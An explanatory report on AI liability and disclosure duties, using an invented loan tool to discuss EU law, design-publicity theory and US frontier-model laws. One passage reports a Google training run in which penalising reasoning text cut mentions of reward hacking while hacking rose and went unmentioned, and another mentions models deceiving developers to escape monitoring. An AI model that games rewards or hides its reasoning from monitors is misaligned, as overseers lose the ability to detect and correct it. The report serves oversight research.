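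When nobody can tell which contribution caused the harm, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts look to British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed the same workers, and nobody could prove whose asbestos caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed that part of the ruling for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could recover full compensation from any one responsible employer. The principle would also be hard to apply to a loan decision, because there is no obvious equivalent of exposure to divide between the developer and the bank.

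### Who has to pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Bauer explains that it also introduces duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts can also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a developer that neglects its design duties may be easier to sue.

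Under the directive, if a defect and someone else's mistake, such as a reviewer's, together cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Suppose an AI system fails to flag a tumour because of a defect, and a radiologist then misses it too. The patient could still claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

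None of this helps the refused loan applicant much, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as national discrimination law or the right to compensation under the GDPR. Those claims would usually be against the bank, which made the decision and handled the applicant's data.

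The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no replacement is planned. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that the proposal excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim they had a human in the loop.

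Bauer's model shows why the contract between the bank and the developer may need to set a payment for each proven error that exceeds the loss it caused. If an error costs the bank €200 and the bank can prove only half of the errors, the developer must pay €400 for each proven error to cover the bank's full loss. The payment must be higher still if the bank checks the tool with a program built on the same underlying AI model, because the program will miss some of the same errors and the bank will prove fewer.

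Courts may refuse to enforce such a clause. English law allows a payment above the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer expects courts in the United States and Austria to keep the payment close to the actual loss. The bank would then recover €200 for half of the errors, an average of €100 per error, and the developer would have less reason to prevent them. Bauer's model is theoretical, and he knows of no court that has accepted effective human oversight as a legitimate interest.

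### Objections to ethical design

A promise to "respect fairness" is too vague to enforce, as critics of ethical design often object, but a limit of one percentage point with a stated sample size is not. Punzi and colleagues offer an intermediate tool, a checklist that turns Articles 9 to 15 into requirements and guiding questions for developers. They have not yet tested whether it improves systems, and a company can answer a guiding question at length without committing itself to anything. The critics' objection therefore has some force until the developer reaches the specific requirements at the bottom of the hierarchy.

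A more difficult objection is that the method lets developers impose their own values, even though a software company has no special authority to decide how many wrongful approvals are worth one wrongful refusal. But the company cannot avoid the choice, because any threshold in the loan tool favours one kind of error over the other. Leaving the choice unstated only makes it harder to challenge. Legislators can settle some questions, such as which forms of discrimination are unlawful, and the developer can let the bank and applicants' representatives help decide the rest.

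Handing these choices to standards bodies only partly solves the problem, because those bodies must answer for whose values they adopt. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Even so, in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

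Companies can also use ethical design as publicity. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for claims about a human in the loop that make a system look safe without explaining what the person does. They recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. Buyers can ask the same about a company's ethical principles. For the loan tool, the developer should be able to show which limit it set before testing, how large a gap it found, and what it changed or held back when a version failed.

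## What developers should disclose, and to whom

A developer that has set a fairness limit for its tool and tested the tool against it can still keep the results to itself. The bank would go on giving refused applicants a reason, such as "income too low", and could call that transparency. But applicants can't tell from that reason whether the bank's rule is sound or whether the tool applies it well, which outsiders most need to check.

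### What a single explanation leaves out

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue in *Transparency as design publicity* that counterfactual explanations, which show people what would have changed the outcome, don't show whether the basis for the decision is justified. An applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with €200 more income a month. That helps her if she can earn more or if the tool used the wrong figure for her income. But she doesn't learn why the bank judges people by monthly income, or whether it should.

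Such explanations can also mislead people about discrimination. If a tool disadvantages an ethnic group through applicants' postcodes, ethnicity will never appear in its explanations. Conversely, an explanation might show that a different ethnicity would have changed the decision, which looks unfair, but the developer may have used ethnicity to make error rates more equal between groups. People can tell whether a tool discriminates only by examining the pattern across many decisions.

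### Design publicity

Loi and colleagues want the public to be able to judge the system as a whole. What they call design publicity has four parts, which they illustrate with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists:

- Value transparency covers the system's goals and why they are worth pursuing. The stadium wants to prevent an attack, treat visitors fairly and avoid disrupting events.
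- Translation transparency covers how the developer turned those goals into something a machine can optimise. The vendor might treat admitting one terrorist as exactly as bad as stopping one innocent visitor, so that the system simply maximises the share of correct classifications. It might define fairness as equal error rates across races and genders.
- Performance transparency covers how well the system meets the goals, on which test data and in which conditions. It may do worse in poor light, for example.
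- Consistency transparency means proof that the operator applies the same rules to everyone, and notice when the rules change.

Developers make many value judgments when they translate a business goal into something a model can predict, and outsiders rarely see them. Loi and colleagues give the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose. It could count everyone who brought in no revenue for a year as lost, or it could exclude people who flew on free promotional tickets during that time. Both definitions serve the same business goal but produce different models.

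Once the stadium's vendor has stated its translation, security experts can object that missing a terrorist is far worse than raising a false alarm. Loi and colleagues welcome such objections. A developer has to state its choices clearly enough for people to dispute them, but it doesn't have to persuade everyone.

### When a wrong decision is still justified

Loi and colleagues also use design publicity to defend individual decisions that turn out to be wrong. A system that predicts uncertain events will make mistakes, because the information needed for perfect predictions may not exist, may cost too much or may be too private to collect. The philosopher John Rawls held that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions, which he judged by their general tendencies. Loi and colleagues apply this idea to algorithms by treating them as institutions. They argue that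 if an algorithm's goals are worth pursuing, it achieves them well enough and the operator applies it consistently, then all its decisions are just, including the mistaken ones.

On this view, an applicant can't demand an exception merely because the system got her case wrong, since the system would stop serving its purpose if everyone got one. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but gives it to the head physician's son without a draw. Even if the lottery is fair, the hospital wrongs the other patients by exempting him from it.

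The argument applies better to forecasts than to the loan tool. Nobody can know today whether a borrower will repay in three years, but when the tool misreads a payslip, the correct figure is on the payslip. An applicant who points out the error is asking the bank to apply its rule properly, and the bank isn't justified in ignoring her just because it has published the tool's design.

Consistency also gives developers a reason to disclose updates. If a developer retrains the tool midweek, the bank might refuse an applicant on Friday whom it would have approved on Monday. Loi and colleagues hold that a developer should at least announce such a change in high-stakes uses and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

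### Complexity is a weak excuse

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who put it into use decided that it was fit for some purpose. Even if nobody can explain how a large neural network works, outsiders can ask these people for their reasons. Kroll would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that the finished system meets the requirements.

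He would also ask whether a harmful result occurred under every alternative or only some. If seasonal workers fared badly under every design the loan tool's developer tried, the problem may lie in the training data. If they fared badly only under the design it chose, the developer accepted that harm in return for some other benefit and should say what that benefit was.

Publishing the source code would not answer these questions, and Kroll considers it neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. In one of his examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could dress up to get a loan. Someone reviewing the reasons for the design would reject the model, even if its code were clear.

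Kroll shows that there are reasons behind a system's design, but those reasons may be poor. He accepts that some developers apply machine learning to whatever data they have, and he calls this malpractice. A duty to disclose would still be useful in such cases, because a developer that could say only "this version scored highest" would reveal how little thought went into the design. Kroll also concedes that people who need information about a design usually can't get it, so he recommends measuring systems from the outside as well.

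### Matching the information to the audience

In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define a system as morally transparent to an audience if those people can obtain and understand enough relevant information to judge how the system supports or conflicts with the values and goals at stake. A company can publish a great deal and still fail this test, for example by burying an important result in a footnote or giving an applicant a technical file that only an engineer could follow.

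Two examples concern credit scoring. A refused applicant needs the reason for the decision in a form that lets her contest it. A civil society organisation that wants to check for discrimination needs much more, including information about the training data, results for different groups and an account of how staff act on the scores.

Hayes and colleagues base the duty to disclose on responsibility for the system, and the recipient doesn't have to be someone the system might harm. The loan tool's developer owes the bank information because the bank can't use the tool responsibly without it. The bank in turn owes applicants an account of how it uses the tool, which it can't give if the developer has told it nothing.

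*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) gives a reason to inform the wider public too. Software concentrates power, which Lazar defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness.

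Lazar argues that good results are usually not enough to justify power. The people who hold it must also follow proper rules and have the right to exercise it. His publicity requirement adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether both conditions hold. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record. The town did choose them, but none can prove it, so a resident has no reason to obey when a constable orders them to pick up litter.

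Lazar concludes that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, but also to the people they make decisions about. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to explain the system if asked. The explanation should cover the rules, the training data, who made which choices, and whether the results are robust. Suppose the developer has two versions of the loan tool that are each right in 97% of cases but disagree about 400 of the day's 10,000 applicants. Neither version is more accurate, so the developer should have to explain how it chose between them.

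The publicity requirement fits public agencies best, because citizens authorise them. A private bank lends its own money, and an applicant can usually try another bank. But if most banks buy the same tool and it misreads an applicant's payslip, they may all refuse the applicant, and the developer has power over borrowers that no public body gave it. The case for public disclosure therefore gets stronger as the developer's market share grows.

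### Nine things to disclose

Together with the need for reliability indicators that outsiders can inspect, these arguments support disclosing nine things.

| What to disclose | Question it answers | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and rejected alternatives | What is the tool for, and why this design? | Everyone needs the purpose; deployers and regulators need the alternatives |
| Data | Whom do the training data represent, and was it right to use them? | Deployers and regulators in detail, the public in summary |
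| Training procedure | What did the developer reward or penalise? | Regulators in detail, deployers in summary |
| Design trade-offs | Which errors did the developer try hardest to avoid, and at whose expense? | Deployers, regulators and the public |
| Test results by group and condition | How often is the tool wrong, and for whom? | Everyone |
| Known failures | When should people not rely on it? | Deployers and regulators, and affected people who could protect themselves |
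| Evidence that the proposed oversight works | Do reviewers catch the errors, and how many correct decisions do they spoil? | Deployers and regulators in detail, the public in summary |
| Later changes | Do the old test results still apply? | Deployers and regulators, and people whose decisions a change could affect |
| Incidents | What harm has the tool done in use? | Regulators and all deployers first, then the public |

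Developers should disclose evidence on oversight even though the reviewers work for the bank. A developer that recommends human review can test it on a sample of reviewers and report the conditions. The bank can then repeat the test with its own staff.

A list of changes is most useful if the developer also keeps the old versions of the system, so that somebody can rerun a disputed decision. Kroll points out that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, and he considers it malpractice not to do so where it matters.

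### A disclosure for the loan tool

A short public disclosure for the invented loan tool might contain the following:

- Purpose: The tool decides applications for personal loans under the buying bank's written rules. It is not suitable for mortgages or business loans. The developer rejected a design that learned from loan officers' past decisions, because it would have copied their mistakes.
- Data: The developer used 400,000 payslips. Only 2% came from seasonal workers, who make up 5% of applicants.
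- Training: The network learned to reproduce income figures that payroll clerks had read from the payslips. It does not learn from reviewers' decisions after release.
- Trade-offs: The tool treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. A setting that gave applicants the benefit of the doubt would have cut wrongful refusals in the test from 144 to 96 but raised wrongful approvals from 156 to 226.
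- Test results: The tool was right in 97% of 10,000 new applications. It was right for 60% of seasonal workers and 98.9% of other applicants. It wrongly refused 2% of qualified applicants from the ethnic majority and 6% of those from a minority. The gap of four percentage points (margin of error 1.9) exceeds the developer's limit of one.
- Known failures: The tool often misreads payslips that cover less than a month, and it sometimes counts a one-off bonus as regular income.
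- Oversight: Trial reviewers with three minutes per case caught 30 of 60 planted errors and wrongly overturned 2% of correct decisions.
- Changes: Version 3.2 has a new payslip reader. All the test results above are for this version.
- Incidents: In February, a large employer's new payslip layout led to 85 wrongful refusals at one bank, which later reversed them. The tool now passes unfamiliar layouts to a person.

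The bank can use these figures to decide where to put its reviewers. If they checked all 10,000 decisions a day, they would correct 150 errors but overturn 194 correct decisions, so wrong decisions would rise from 300 to 344. If they checked only the 500 seasonal workers' applications, they would correct 100 errors and overturn six correct decisions. That would leave 206 wrong decisions and take 25 hours of work instead of 500.

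This assumes that reviewers do as well on seasonal workers' cases as on other cases, which the bank should test. But even if they caught only 37% of the errors, the low end of the trial's margin of error, selective review would leave 232 wrong decisions.

A regulator would probably start with the fairness gap and ask why the developer released a version that didn't meet its own limit. A consumer group could dispute the decision to treat both kinds of error as equally bad. An applicant needs far less. If she does seasonal work, she should learn that the tool often misreads payslips like hers, which income figure it used, and how to get a person to check it.

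The developer could also have truthfully advertised the same tool as "97% accurate, with human review", but that would not have helped anyone do these things.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers already have several formats for such disclosures. In 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Lazar cites them as an attempt to establish norms about which data developers may use for training.

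Model cards followed in 2019. They describe a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. In a 2024 update on its responsible AI work, Google compared them to nutrition labels and said that the industry had adopted them.

System cards cover both a model and the product around it, including safeguards. OpenAI publishes system cards and a separate series of "misalignment reports and notices", which suits problems discovered between releases. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers training, safeguards, monitoring after launch and tests by outside organisations.

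For the loan tool, a datasheet would cover the payslips, and a model card would cover the purpose and test results. The developer would have to add the evidence about reviewers, since these formats mainly describe data, models and products.

Timing also affects how useful a disclosure is, because a bank needs the information before it starts using a system. The Fortune article *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google published its document on that model's risks weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the document "meager".

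### What a training record can reveal

Google's disclosures about Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced in October 2026, include a finding that outsiders could hardly have made by testing the finished product. The finding concerns the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers, who use it to check on models, though the text can be incomplete, as the paper's title indicates.

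Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly, to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

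If the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run after Google had removed visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

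Tests of a finished model might reveal that it takes shortcuts, but they would be much less likely to reveal that training had made its written reasoning a worse guide to those shortcuts. If the loan tool wrote out its reasoning and the bank's reviewers relied on that reasoning to find errors, the bank would need to know whether the developer had penalised anything in the text, which it could find out only from the developer's training records.

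The run was small and not part of any production model, so it is evidence about a training method rather than a defect in Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other developers can learn from the mistake because Google published it.

### Secrets, gaming and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Hayes and colleagues accept that detailed disclosure could expose personal data or let competitors copy a model. But a competitor can't rebuild the loan tool from its error rate for seasonal workers. The trade-secret objection is much stronger for the model itself and the training data than for the test results, known failures and incidents that banks and applicants most need.

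How serious a problem gaming is depends on what people could do with the information. If the bank publishes its income threshold, an honest applicant can use it only by earning more or asking for a smaller loan. If people could fool a system by dressing well, as in Kroll's example, the system has a flaw that its developer should fix. But a list of the features the tool checks to detect fake payslips would mainly help forgers, so the developer should give it only to people who must test those checks. The same applies to security weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed.

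Disclosure also costs money, especially for a small company, but a careful developer will already have most of the information because it needs test results and design records for its own work. Sharing them can save money overall. If a test takes experts 500 hours, twenty banks would spend 10,000 hours running their own versions. Each bank should still check a smaller sample of its own applicants, since they may differ from those in the developer's test.

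Hayes and colleagues propose handling these conflicts by giving different audiences different levels of access. For the loan tool, the public could read the short disclosure. Banks could also see the full test reports, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and regulators and independent auditors could examine the training data, the forgery checks and the model itself. Hayes and colleagues require that whoever restricts access document and justify each restriction, and that at least one agency with sufficient powers be able to see the confidential parts.

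Graded access fits less easily with Lazar's publicity requirement, because citizens can't check evidence that only a regulator sees. They can still judge the regulator's independence, the scope of its examination and its conclusions if it publishes that information. Technical methods may help too. Loi and colleagues cite research suggesting that an operator can prove it applied the same rules to everyone without revealing the rules.

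The public disclosure should therefore list what the developer has withheld, why, and who has seen it. It could say that an independent auditor tested the forgery checks with 500 fake payslips, and give the share that passed without explaining how they got through.

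## What disclosure laws require of developers

The EU AI Act will require the loan tool's developer to provide much of the information in the sample disclosure, spread across a technical file for regulators, a manual for the bank and an entry in a public database. No law requires the developer to publish everything in the sample disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for companies that build the most powerful AI models, but those laws do not cover a loan tool.

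### The technical file for regulators

The developer of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep that documentation up to date. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is written for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries authorise to assess products before sale.

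The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system. For the loan tool, the main items are:

- its purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones
- the main design choices, with the developer's reasons and assumptions, and what the tool optimises for
- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them
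- the tests, the measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and test reports that the responsible staff have signed and dated
- the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups
- an assessment of the human oversight the tool needs
- changes to the tool over its lifetime, and a plan for monitoring it after sale

This would answer many of Kroll's questions about the reasons behind a design, but the list does not mention designs the developer considered and rejected. The loan tool's developer would have to explain in the file that the tool treats wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals as equally bad, but could probably leave out the alternative setting that gave applicants the benefit of the doubt.

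The file may also never be read by anyone outside the company. Among the uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems currently go to a notified body, according to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendment. The loan tool's developer will assess its own product, and a regulator will see the file only if it asks for it.

The amendment did not change what the file must contain, but it lets more companies use a simplified form. Small and medium-sized companies could already use one, and companies that have just outgrown that category now can too. Notified bodies must accept the form. Whether regulators lose any information depends on how much detail the Commission's form requires. The Commission will also publish a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, instead of the binding one it was going to set.

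Under another change, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation they need for their work through the regulator that supervises the AI system. The regulator must ask the developer for it if necessary. If an equality body suspected the loan tool was discriminatory, it could get the error rates for different ethnic groups, even though applicants could not.

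Developers must also report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It is unclear whether this would include the incident in the sample disclosure, in which a new payslip layout led to 85 wrongful refusals, because the developer would have to report it only if the refusals breached one of those fundamental rights laws, such as a ban on discrimination or the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

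### The manual for the bank

The bank receives instructions for use, not the technical file. These instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the developer measured and how, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and explain how to interpret the output and the logs.

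The developer must report the system's performance for specific groups, and describe the training and test data, only "when appropriate", so the loan tool's developer might argue that a separate figure for seasonal workers is unnecessary. But the duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy is not limited in this way. A developer that knows the tool misreads payslips covering less than a month has to tell the bank, whether or not it publishes the 60% accuracy rate for seasonal workers. The gap between ethnic groups is a known risk to fundamental rights, so the manual would also have to mention it in some form.

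The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures. The developer could meet this requirement by writing that an employee should check every refusal of a seasonal worker. Article 13 does not explicitly require the developer to disclose that reviewers in its own trial missed half of the planted errors, though the bank would need to know this before relying on such checks.

The amendment left Article 13 unchanged but postponed it, along with Article 11, to December 2027 for listed uses. It also spelled out what a developer must provide to another company that turns its product into a high-risk system. Suppose a company sells software for reading invoices, and a customer turns it into a tool that decides loans. The customer becomes the developer of the high-risk system. The software company must give the customer enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations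 and ways the software fails, and let it run tests. The software company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

### What the public can see

Developers of most listed high-risk systems must register them in an EU database before selling them. The entry is mostly administrative. It includes the developer's name, the system's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, and the countries where the system is available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page also lists the electronic instructions for use. According to the Commission's *Article 71* page, the public must be able to read the entries, which should be machine-readable.

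So the accuracy figures and known risks in the bank's manual will become public too. A consumer group could compare the manuals of every registered loan tool and ask why one developer reports results for seasonal workers and another does not. But developers may write their manuals more vaguely if they know competitors and critics will read them.

Some systems are not listed publicly. Those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section without their instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI in regulated products such as medical devices does not have to be registered under this rule unless its use is also on the Act's list.

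Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system and summarise their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private banks do not have to do this, so an applicant could look up the loan tool in the database but would not find which banks use it.

The amendment shortened the entry for listed systems that the developer considers exempt because they pose no significant risk. The developer must still name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. It must keep a written assessment that authorities can request, but outsiders have less information to challenge a doubtful claim with.

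It is uncertain when registration becomes compulsory. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration rule is in the fifth section, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and it seems unlikely that a developer must register a system as high-risk before those rules apply. The European Commission's site for the database, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is labelled "POC", probably short for proof of concept.

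The notice duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. As the European Commission summarises them, developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Organisations that use AI must tell people about deepfakes and about systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features. The amendment gave developers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

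These duties would barely affect the loan tool, unless the bank replaced it with an agent that writes to applicants. They require disclosing that AI is in use, but not how well it works. Organisations must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act sets no standard for how many errors the reviewer must catch.

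### General-purpose models

The loan tool's developer may have bought the language model that reads its payslips. Article 53 requires the company that built the model to disclose information to three audiences. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it must:

- keep technical documentation, including its training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request
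- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

The company must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

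The public summary follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It groups training data by source, such as public datasets, licensed data, web pages and data from users, and lists the most heavily used web domains. The summary is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a developer copied its site, but much less useful to the loan tool's developer, who needs to know how well the model reads payslips.

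Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as risk that is specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These reports go to regulators, so the public may learn nothing from them.

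### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code to help developers meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies receive their items without asking. National authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office, give a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need.

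Under this division, the loan tool's developer would learn what types of data the model's developer used, which broad sources the data came from and how it was cleaned. It would not learn which languages, countries or subjects the data covered, what the model's developer did about bias, or why the model's developer made its main training choices. The form reserves those items for authorities, even though the loan tool's developer must itself look for bias.

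The form also has no entry for test results, so a company could complete it without giving any error rates, even though Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. The loan tool's developer would have to get these results through its contract with the supplier or run its own tests.

The safety chapter also requires signatories to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. They commit to sending a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* notes that the Commission considered these reporting commitments adequate for now, although the Code has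 no formal performance indicators.

The Commission's list of signatories includes 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. Major Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. These companies must still comply with the Act if they put models on the EU market, but they have to show compliance in some other way, as xAI does for transparency and copyright.

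Signing the Code has practical benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code and will trust them more. But under the Act, only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity. Following the Code is only evidence of compliance, which the Commission can find insufficient. A signatory that completed the form but left companies building on its model unaware of a serious limitation could still breach Article 53.

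The amendment left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged but confirmed the Code's limited status. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through a formal legal act. The European Union removed that power because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

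California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That cutoff is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The danger must also take one of several forms, such as help with making biological weapons, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law does not define "meaningful", an omission Green also criticized in earlier oversight rules.

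When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. Anyone can therefore read some test results that the EU's rules would send only to the AI Office. Large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of risks from using the models internally.

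The company can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. That description is close to the list of withheld information that a good public disclosure should contain. The company must also keep the full version for five years.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Wrong financial advice from a model would not count as a critical safety incident, even if it reached thousands of people.

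New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A company that had to report the same incident in both states would in practice follow New York's deadline. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits from 2028.

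Federal law could still override all three. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. No federal statute appears to have displaced these laws by November 2026, when New York was registering developers under the RAISE Act.

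### Explanations and trade secrets

None of these laws gives the refused loan applicant a right to the developer's documents. Her strongest claim is under the GDPR, which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what that phrase means when a company says its logic is a trade secret.

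An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed CK's finances as too weak. CK asked how the assessment had been made. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given enough information, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to enforce it. CK challenged the refusal, and a court in Vienna referred the case to the Court of Justice.

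The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the applicant's right of access against the company's interests and decides how much she may see. A country cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that trade secrets always override the right of access, as Austrian law effectively did.

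The ruling stops companies from deciding for themselves that secrecy overrides the right to an explanation. It does not give applicants evidence that a system is reliable, because the right covers only the use of their own data. CK could learn why the assessment came out as it did, but not how often Dun & Bradstreet's assessments were wrong. Loi and colleagues criticised explanations of the kind the Court suggested for not showing whether the basis for a decision is justified.

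The duty falls on whoever makes the automated decision, which for the loan tool is the bank. The bank cannot explain a procedure it does not understand, so the ruling gives it a good reason to demand an explanation from the developer before buying the tool. But the Court was interpreting the GDPR and did not decide what a developer may withhold under the AI Act.

### What each law makes developers reveal

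The table compares the main duties. The last column follows California's SB 53, with New York's deadline added.

| Subject | EU rules for high-risk systems | EU rules for general-purpose models | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Regulators, deployers and usually the public | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | The public |
| Data | Details to regulators, some to deployers when appropriate | Summary to the public, details to regulators on request | No specific duty |
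| Training | Methods, main design choices and reasons to regulators | Main steps and reasons to regulators on request | No specific duty |
| Tests | Full reports to regulators, accuracy figures to deployers and usually the public | Evaluation results to regulators on request | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the public |
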